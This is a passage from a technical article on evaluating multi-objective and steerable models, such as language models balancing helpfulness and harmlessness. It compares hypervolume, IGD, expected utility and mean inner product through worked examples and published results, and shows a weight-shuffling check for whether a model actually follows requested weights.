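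A uniform bonus also treats a point on one objective as worth a point on every other. If a tester multiplies the harmlessness scores by 10, A needs a bonus of 3.5 and B needs 10, so A now has the better result instead of B. The multiplicative version avoids this by using the smallest factor instead of the smallest bonus. A needs to multiply its scores by 1.33 and B by 1.125, on either scale. This version works like the approximation ratio and also needs scores with a meaningful zero. Li and colleagues use the same idea to guarantee that their algorithm matches every point of the true front within a chosen factor.

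### A language-model comparison by factors

Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, use scores with a meaningful zero. They decide how much weight to give each of two training sets, one higher-quality and one lower-quality, when fine-tuning a language model. The inner problem is to train the model on the weighted mixture. The outer problem is to adjust the mixture so that the model does well on five sets of sample answers, which the researchers chose for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The score on each objective is 1 divided by the model's loss on the answers for that objective.

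Zhang and colleagues ran their method, WC-Penalty, with five weight vectors, each with 0.96 on one objective and 0.01 on each of the others. They compared it with MOML and MoCo, two earlier algorithms for such nested problems. In their table for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a method compared with itself gets 1, which is consistent with the multiplicative indicator.

| | WC-Penalty | MOML | MoCo |
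|---|---|---|---|
| Factor the baseline needs to match WC-Penalty | – | 1.167 | 1.239 |
| Factor WC-Penalty needs to match the baseline | – | 0.975 | 0.898 |
| Hypervolume | 4.87 | 0.848 | 0.000849 |

Because the factor is below 1, WC-Penalty's scores could all fall by 2.5% and its set would still cover MOML's. So WC-Penalty's set dominates both baselines. The lead doesn't depend on having five runs, since four of them each cover MOML on their own. The remaining run needs a factor of 1.020, so it and MOML are incomparable.

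WC-Penalty's hypervolume is about 5,700 times MoCo's, yet MoCo would match it if its scores were 24% higher. The ratio is most likely this large because the reference point is just below MoCo's scores on at least one objective, so MoCo's box has almost no width there. The factor of 1.24 is easier to interpret, although it is based on the model's loss, as are the scores in Panacea's chat tests.

### Pooling the results into one front

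Many indicators compare each model with the true Pareto front, which is unknown for language models. Evaluators therefore often use a pooled front instead, which they build by merging the results of all the compared models and discarding every dominated point.

The pooled front for Models A and B has seven points. Two of them, (1,9) and (9,1), come from A, and the other five are all of B's points. A simple measure is the share of the front that comes from each model, which is 2/7 for A and 5/7 for B.

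This measure is sometimes called coverage too. *A Case Study on Optimization of Warehouses* (Lesch, Müller and colleagues, 2021) defines coverage as the share of a reference front that an algorithm found. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a study of language models, uses two-set coverage to compare pairs of methods but calls the result "Dominance" and uses "Coverage" for something else. To compare all methods at once, it measures each method's portion of the pooled front by length along each axis. A model's share by length can differ a lot from its share by count. B supplies most of the points, but they span only 2 of the front's 8 units of helpfulness. The gaps between B's end points and A's have to be assigned to one of the models, and the result depends largely on the rule for assigning them.

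Counts of non-dominated points have the same weakness, because near-duplicates can all be non-dominated and each one adds to the count. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) introduces a method for steering a model while it generates text, and reports how many of seven settings each method places on the Pareto front. Swiss-Knife places four, while Multi-Objective Decoding and ARGS, another method that steers during generation, place two each. Rewarded Soup places five, the most of these four methods, but they are clumped together, with a spacing of 0.0865 against Swiss-Knife's 0.0024.

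### Inverted generational distance

Inverted generational distance, or IGD, uses the pooled front as a target. For each point $p$ of the front $P$, the tester finds the straight-line distance to the model's nearest point, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{IGD}(X)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{x\in X}\lVert p-x\rVert.$$

A lower average distance is better. Model A has distance 0 to its own two points and distances of 2, 1.58, 1.41, 1.58 and 2 to B's five, for an average of 1.23 over the seven points. Model B has distance 0 to its own five points and 5.10 to each of A's two, for an average of 1.46. A therefore scores better, although B supplies five of the seven points on the front.

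This happens because IGD counts any difference as distance, including differences in the model's favour. The distance from A's (1,9) to B's nearest point, (6,8), is large because B is 5 points more helpful there, even though it is only 1 point less harmless. A variant called IGD+ counts only the shortfalls, and it gives 1.23 for A and 0.29 for B.

For the same reason, IGD is not Pareto-compliant. Suppose a tester compares Model A with two models that ignore their weights, one always scoring (6,6) and the other (7,7). The pooled front is (1,9), (4,8), (7,7), (8,4) and (9,1). The model at (6,6) has an IGD of 3.75 and the model at (7,7) has 3.79, so the worse model gets the better score because it is closer to A's extreme points.

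The number of tested weights matters too, because each point on the front counts equally in the average. Suppose the tester runs B at nine weights, with the new scores halfway between the old ones, and leaves A at five. The pooled front now has eleven points, nine of them from B.

| Measure (lower is better) | A, five weights | B, five weights | A, five weights | B, nine weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
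| IGD, average distance | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| IGD, root of summed squares | 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| IGD+ | 1.23 | 0.29 | 1.37 | 0.18 |

B now has the better average distance, although neither model has changed. The extra points add zeros to B's average and more nonzero distances to A's. With nine weights for both models, A is better again, with an average of 1.02 to B's 1.33.

The second row uses Ibrahim and colleagues' formula, the square root of the summed squared distances divided by the number of points. Squaring makes B's two long distances count for more, so A wins even when B has nine weights. Two papers could therefore report "IGD" on the same scores and name different winners.

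Averaging the gaps keeps any single point from deciding the result. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, reports both the largest epsilon gap to any point of the front and the mean of the gaps. On the seven-point front, the mean gap is 1.14 for A and 0.29 for B. But with a pooled front, a model can still lose its lead by improving. If B's (7,7) rises to (8,8), B's other four points drop off the front. Only (1,9), (8,8) and (9,1) remain, and the mean gap becomes 0.67 for both models.

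### Pooled fronts in the Pareto-Lenient Consensus study

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a pooled front to evaluate Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which trains a model by reinforcement learning on several rewards at once. When a training step would hurt one objective but help the others enough, PLC discounts the harm so that conflicting objectives don't stop training too early.

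The main experiments start from Llama 3.1 8B and use HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. The baselines include Rewarded Soup, Rewards-in-Context, models trained on one objective, and GAPO, which looks for updates that improve every objective. To build the fronts, Tan and colleagues put weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on one objective and the remaining weight on the other. They never use 0 or 1, so the fronts don't show what happens when a user cares about only one objective.

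The PLC paper builds its reference front from the non-dominated points of all the evaluated algorithms and calculates IGD with the averaging formula. It reports that PLC beats the baselines on IGD and the other front measures, but it gives the IGD values only in charts. On BeaverTails, PLC's hypervolume is 31.7% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context.

The IGD result adds less than it seems to. Tan and colleagues describe PLC's front as enveloping all the baselines. If that holds for every point, the pooled front consists only of PLC's points, so PLC's IGD is zero by construction and each baseline's IGD is its distance from PLC. These distances show how far behind each baseline is, but they are not independent evidence that PLC is best. IGD also has the problem in the table above. If another algorithm added many points in one region, every algorithm's average would change, and Li and Yao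 note that different reference sets can easily give inconsistent results.

### Counting prompt by prompt

All of these measures use average scores. An evaluator can instead compare two models' answers to each prompt and count how often one answer dominates the other. *GTAlign* (2025) does this with two objectives, the benefit to the user and the benefit to the language model. It counts the test cases in which its own method's solution dominates a baseline's and those in which the baseline's solution dominates, and ignores the rest.

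Like win rates, these counts can disagree with the averages, because a very large gap on one prompt can outweigh small gaps on several others. A model's average can also dominate another model's average when none of its individual answers dominates the other model's answer. For example, a model that scores (9,3) on one prompt and (3,9) on another averages (6,6). This dominates the average of a model that scores (5,5) on both prompts, but neither of the first model's answers dominates the second's.

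In Tan and colleagues' comparison, a language model judged answers to 500 prompts on a scale of 0 to 10, with equal weights on the two objectives. PLC averaged 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, while GAPO averaged 5.18 and 8.87. PLC's average dominates GAPO's, and the differences are several standard errors. But individual scores varied by about 2 points around these averages. If they were independent and normally distributed, PLC's answer would dominate on about 32% of prompts and GAPO's on about 19%, and neither would dominate on the other half. Ignoring the undecided prompts would give PLC a win rate of 63%, so a paper that counts this way should also report how many prompts it left out.

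*GTAlign* also builds a pooled front from all methods and all test cases. Because this compares answers to different prompts, an ordinary answer to an easy prompt can remove the best possible answer to a hard one from the front. *GTAlign*'s definition removes a point only if another is strictly better on both objectives. Under that rule, A's (4,8) and (8,4) would stay on the pooled front of Models A and B, because the B points that beat them on one objective only tie them on the other. The front would then have nine points instead of seven, and A's share would be 4/9 instead of 2/7.

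## Checking whether each requested weight produced its own result

Suppose the developer of the invented Model A accidentally swaps two labels, so that the model treats a weight on helpfulness as a weight on harmlessness. A user who asks only for helpfulness now gets (1,9), and a user who asks only for harmlessness gets (9,1). The reversed model produces the same five score vectors, so its hypervolume measured from (0,0) is still 54, its sparsity is still 9, and its spacing under city-block distance is still 0. Model B still covers 60% of its points, and it still covers none of Model B's.

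None of these indicators takes the weights as input, so none can detect the swap. Counting the weights at which one model dominates the other doesn't detect it either, even though this compares the models weight by weight. B dominates the reversed model only at weight 0.5, as it did the original, because at every other weight each model is still ahead on one objective.

A partial swap is easier to miss than a complete one, which anyone would notice after reading a few answers. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found a partial swap in an agent that plays a version of the game Snake. Users can put separate weights on eating food, eating the remains of other snakes and avoiding collisions. The more weight the agent received on eating remains, the less it earned from eating them. The researchers suspect a problem in the reward design.

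### Two averages of the weighted sum

Mean inner product does use the weights. At each tested weight vector $w_i$, the tester takes the score vector $r(w_i)$ that the model produced there, computes the weighted sum, and averages over the $n$ tested weights:

$$\mathrm{MIP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\cdot r(w_i).$$

Model A's five weighted sums are 9, 7, 6, 7 and 9, so its mean inner product is 7.6. The reversed model gets 1, 5, 6, 5 and 1, which average 3.6.

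Expected utility looks similar, but at each weight it uses the best vector in the whole solution set $S$, whether or not the model produced it at that weight:

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{s\in S}\, w_i\cdot s.$$

Expected utility is 7.6 for both Model A and the reversed model. For the user who wants only helpfulness, the formula uses (9,1) from the set, although the reversed model gives that user (1,9). De las Heras Molins and colleagues call the assumption behind this step perfect rationality, meaning that the system always executes the best available behaviour for the stated preference. If it doesn't, expected utility is higher than what users actually get on average.

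Expected utility is a reasonable measure when someone can look through all the results and choose. It also has an advantage over hypervolume for users whose preferences are weighted sums. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls hypervolume inapplicable for such users, because it is only suitable if every non-dominated result could be useful to somebody. For example, adding (4,4) to a set that contains (1,9) and (9,1) raises the hypervolume from 17 to 26 but leaves expected utility unchanged, because no weighted sum ranks (4,4) first.

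The difference between the two averages measures how much utility users lose, on average, when the model gives them a result other than its best one for their weight. It is 4 for the reversed model and 0 for the original. For Model B it is 0.1, since B's expected utility is 7.6 and its mean inner product is 7.5. A user who puts 0.25 on helpfulness gets (6.5,7.5) from B, worth 7.25, but could have had (6,8), worth 7.5, by entering 0 instead. A developer can recover this loss without retraining, with a table that maps each requested weight to the setting that serves it best. The developer should build the table on different prompts from those used in the final test.

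Separate prompts matter because expected utility picks the best of several noisy scores, so noise inflates it, as happens with hypervolume. In the earlier example, Model C measures (8,7) once, (7,8) once and (7,7) at the other three weights. Its expected utility is 7.8, above the true 7.5. Its mean inner product is between 7.0 and 7.4, depending on which weights got the (8,7) and (7,8) scores, and averages 7.2 over all possible assignments. Mean inner product never selects a best score, so errors that average zero don't bias it.

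Mean inner product isn't Pareto-compliant for sets, though. If every score of the reversed model rose by 0.5, its set would dominate the original Model A's, but its mean inner product would be 4.1, compared with 7.6 for Model A. However, a model whose score vector dominates another model's at every tested weight never has the lower mean inner product.

Papers don't use the names consistently. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines expected utility with the maximum, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues do. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), on controlling humanoid robots, and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the name for the average without the maximum, which is the mean inner product. *One Policy, Many Styles* cites de las Heras Molins and colleagues for its definition,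 although theirs includes the maximum. The reversed model would have an "expected utility" of 7.6 with the maximum and 3.6 without it, so a paper needs to print its formula.

### Shuffling the weights

Lin et al. and Xie et al. write that a larger mean inner product means the answers match the specified preferences more closely. *ProSocialAlign* (2025), which also steers language models while they generate text, interprets the mean inner product as similarity between the answer and the user's weights. Model C is a counterexample to both interpretations because it ignores its weights but has a mean inner product of 7.5, equal to Model B's and only 0.1 below Model A's.

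An inner product grows with the size of the scores as well as with their match to the weights. For a user who puts 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness, scores of (2,6) are in exactly the requested proportion, but their weighted sum is only 5. Model C's scores of (7.5,7.5) have a weighted sum of 7.5, and the user is right to prefer them. Some researchers do aim for a literal match. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a language model under a constraint that keeps an answer's rewards close to the preference vector, measured by mean squared difference. By that criterion alone, rewards of (0.5,0.5) satisfy a preference of (0.5,0.5) better than rewards of (0.9,0.9), although the second answer is better on both objectives.

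A tester can separate the two influences by splitting the mean inner product. Let $\bar w_j$ be the average tested weight on objective $j$ and $\bar r_j$ the model's average score on it. Then

$$\mathrm{MIP}=\sum_{j}\bar w_j\,\bar r_j+\sum_{j}\mathrm{Cov}(w_j,r_j),$$

where the covariance is taken over the tested weights, dividing by $n$. The first sum is what the model would get on average if someone dealt its results to the weights at random. The second is the gain from giving each result to the right weight.

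| Model | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Mean inner product | Average after shuffling | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.6 | +2.0 |
| A reversed | 54 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 | −2.0 |
| B | 61.5 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 56.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Models B and C tie at 7.5. C has better average scores, and B makes up the difference by responding to the requested weights. Model A has the worst average scores and gains the most from steering.

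The shuffle needs no new answers or reward model calls. The tester randomly reassigns the existing score vectors to the tested weights, recomputes the mean inner product, and repeats this a thousand times. The formula already gives the average of those shuffles, so the repetitions show how large a gain could arise by chance. In the noisy example with Model C, the largest possible gain is 0.2. It occurs in one ordering out of 20, so an evaluator who saw it should not conclude that the model responds to its weights.

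The size of the gain matters more than how rarely a shuffled ordering matches it. Models A and B each have the best of the 120 possible orderings of their five results, so a significance test wouldn't distinguish them, although A's gain is four times B's. Shuffling the weights is also a quick way to check any other indicator. If the indicator's value doesn't change, it can't be evidence that a model follows the weights. Hypervolume, spacing, sparsity, coverage and expected utility all fail this check.

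Subtracting the shuffled average also removes the effect of the reward models' arbitrary zero points. Lin and colleagues report that their method, PARM, raised mean inner product from GenARM's 0.80 to 2.59, an increase of 223.8%. If both reward models added 1 to every score, the figures would be 1.80 and 3.59, and the increase would be 99%. The difference would remain 1.79, so it is more useful than the percentage. Rescaling one objective's scores still changes mean inner product and can change how it ranks models.

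The choice of test weights also affects the ranking. If the tester uses nine evenly spaced weights instead of five, and the new results fall halfway between their neighbours, Model A's mean inner product drops to 7.33 and Model B's to 7.42. Model C stays at 7.5 and moves from joint last with B to first. Model A does best at the two end weights, which are two of the five weights in the smaller grid but only two of the nine in the larger one. Averaging over weights means averaging over an assumed population of users, and that population differs between papers. *One Policy, Many Styles* draws 50 weight vectors from a distribution that favours the extremes, to match its training. In their test with three objectives, Lin and colleagues use 36 weight vectors, 30 of which give no weight to at least one objective. Those choices may suit the intended users, but a paper should justify its weights as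 representative of those users.

### When hypervolume and mean inner product disagree

Both Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues compared GenARM with Multi-Objective Decoding. Lin and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, using a variant of Multi-Objective Decoding in which smaller specialised models guide the large one. The 2025 results in the table come from Lin and colleagues, and the 2026 result comes from Xie and colleagues.

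| Test | Hypervolume, GenARM | Hypervolume, decoding | Mean inner product, GenARM | Mean inner product, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 7B model | 99.34 | 89.96 | 0.80 | 2.15 |
| 2025, 65B model | 114.76 | 96.57 | 1.81 | 2.94 |
| 2026, 7B model | 97.68 | 88.73 | 1.78 | 2.36 |

In all three tests, GenARM has a larger hypervolume and a smaller mean inner product than Multi-Objective Decoding. GenARM therefore offers more to a developer who wants to search the results for a good setting, but a user who enters weights and accepts the answer does better on average with Multi-Objective Decoding. Lin and colleagues blame GenARM's separately trained guiding models, which they say can conflict when combined. That would fit a model with some very good settings and others that give poor results to the users who request them. The averages alone can't confirm this, because generally poor scores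 can also lower the mean inner product, and neither paper reports a shuffled average.

Between the two 7B tests, GenARM's hypervolume barely changed, but its mean inner product more than doubled, rising by 0.98. The other three methods that both groups tested gained only 0.16 to 0.21 in mean inner product. The two groups' set-ups differed, so the cause is unclear, but this shows that a nearly constant hypervolume doesn't guarantee similar results for users.

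The disagreement is sharper in the summarisation test by Lee and colleagues, where Panacea had the lowest hypervolume but the highest mean inner product. The last column below is the published worst value plus the published gap between the best-served and worst-served weights.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Weighted sum at worst-served weights | Weighted sum at best-served weights |
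|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soup | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.684 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.072 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.080 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 2.521 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 1.871 |

Panacea ranked last on hypervolume, so someone who looked through all eleven of its settings for a summary style that does well on both objectives would probably find less to choose from than with the other methods. But it ranked first on mean inner product, so users who entered their weights and took the result got the highest weighted sum, averaged over the eleven weights.

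Panacea's performance varies widely across weights, which that average doesn't show. It is ahead of every other method at its best weights but behind all of them at its worst. A person whose priorities match Panacea's worst weights would do better with any of the other four methods, even at that method's own worst weights.

The two rankings can both be correct because a weighted sum and an area measure different things. Panacea's best weighted sum implies a score of at least 2.52 on one objective at some setting. If the other score there is only slightly above the reference point, that setting produces a long, thin rectangle with little area, but it suits users who care mainly about the high-scoring objective. Differences in scale between the objectives may also contribute, because the mean inner product favours methods that do well on the raw score that varies more.

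Panacea's last place on hypervolume is better supported than its first place on mean inner product. Over five seeds, its hypervolume is nearly ten standard errors below the next lowest, while its mean inner product is only about two standard errors above that of Bone Soups. On both question-answering tasks, the two indicators rank MAESTRO first, Bone Soups second and Rewarded Soup third. They differ only in the order of the last two methods on one task.

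### Comparing with a model that ignores its weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the problem directly, using game-playing agents rather than language models. They chose three games and split each game's reward into three objectives:

- a simplified team battle game (MOBA), with rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers and a penalty for dying;
- Snake, with the three objectives already described;
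- Tetris, with rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them.

In each game they compared a steerable agent, which received the weights as input, with two agents that couldn't respond to them. One had the same multi-objective training but never saw the weights. The other was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a single fixed reward. They trained 30 agents of each kind with different random seeds and selected the best runs by success in the game and return under equal weights. They then ran 30 batches of games per agent, giving the steerable one a different weight vector for each batch.

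| Agent | MOBA: hypervolume | MOBA: expected utility | Snake: hypervolume | Snake: expected utility | Tetris: hypervolume | Tetris: expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 0.37 | 1.69 | 1.02 | 1.97 | 0.43 | 5.82 |
| Same training, no weights | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.12 | 5.71 |
| Ordinary PPO | 1.33 | 2.31 | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.13 | 5.68 |

The ordinary agent beat the steerable one on both indicators in MOBA and Snake, although it ignored the weights. In Tetris the steerable agent led on both. De las Heras Molins and colleagues conclude that these indicators don't consistently identify the only agent that a user can control. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the weights and the returns, didn't reliably identify it either. The two agents tied at 0.783 in Snake. Such ties are unsurprising, because a model that ignores the weights can still score well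 above zero, as the invented Model C does with 0.84 out of a possible 1.

One objection is that the ordinary agent may simply have been stronger. The appendix of the same paper supports this, reporting that PPO tended to outperform both of the other agents. The MOBA hypervolume suggests how much stronger it was. Returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is 0.1 below the worst, so the largest possible hypervolume is $1.1^3 = 1.331$. The ordinary agent's was 1.3302 before rounding, which means it came very close to the best return that any of the three agents achieved on all three objectives at once. Almost every user would therefore have been better off with it, whatever their weights. Hypervolume and expected utility correctly indicated which agent was more useful, and would mislead only someone who took them as evidence of control.

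Tuning may also explain part of the steerable agent's disadvantage. De las Heras Molins and colleagues used the software's default settings in MOBA and Snake and searched for better ones only in Tetris, the one game where the agent had the largest hypervolume. They do not report how much hypervolume varied across seeds, so small differences in the table are hard to interpret.

The middle row of the table is a better test of whether hypervolume can detect control, because those agents had the same kind of training. The steerable agent's hypervolume is more than three times as large in Snake and Tetris, but only 6% larger in MOBA. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring control with the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return, which runs from −1 to 1. In MOBA it was 0.74 for experience, 0.52 for avoiding death and 0.06 for towers, so the agent followed two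 of its three controls even though its hypervolume was only slightly larger.

For a language model, the easiest baseline of this kind is the steerable model itself, with equal weights entered for every user. The tester computes the mean inner product from the scores already collected at that setting. Model A gets 6 with equal weights and 7.6 with the requested weights, while Model B gets 7 and 7.5. Each comparison uses the same model, so a difference in overall strength can't explain the gain.

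A more demanding test is whether users would be better off with a separate baseline that can't be steered, such as one model trained on equal weights. The tester should compare the weighted sums at each weight as well as on average. If Model C is the baseline, Model A is ahead by only 0.1 on average. For users who care about a single objective, Model A scores 9 and Model C scores 7.5. For the users in between, Model A scores 7, 6 and 7, and they would all do better with Model C, even though it doesn't adjust to their requested weights.
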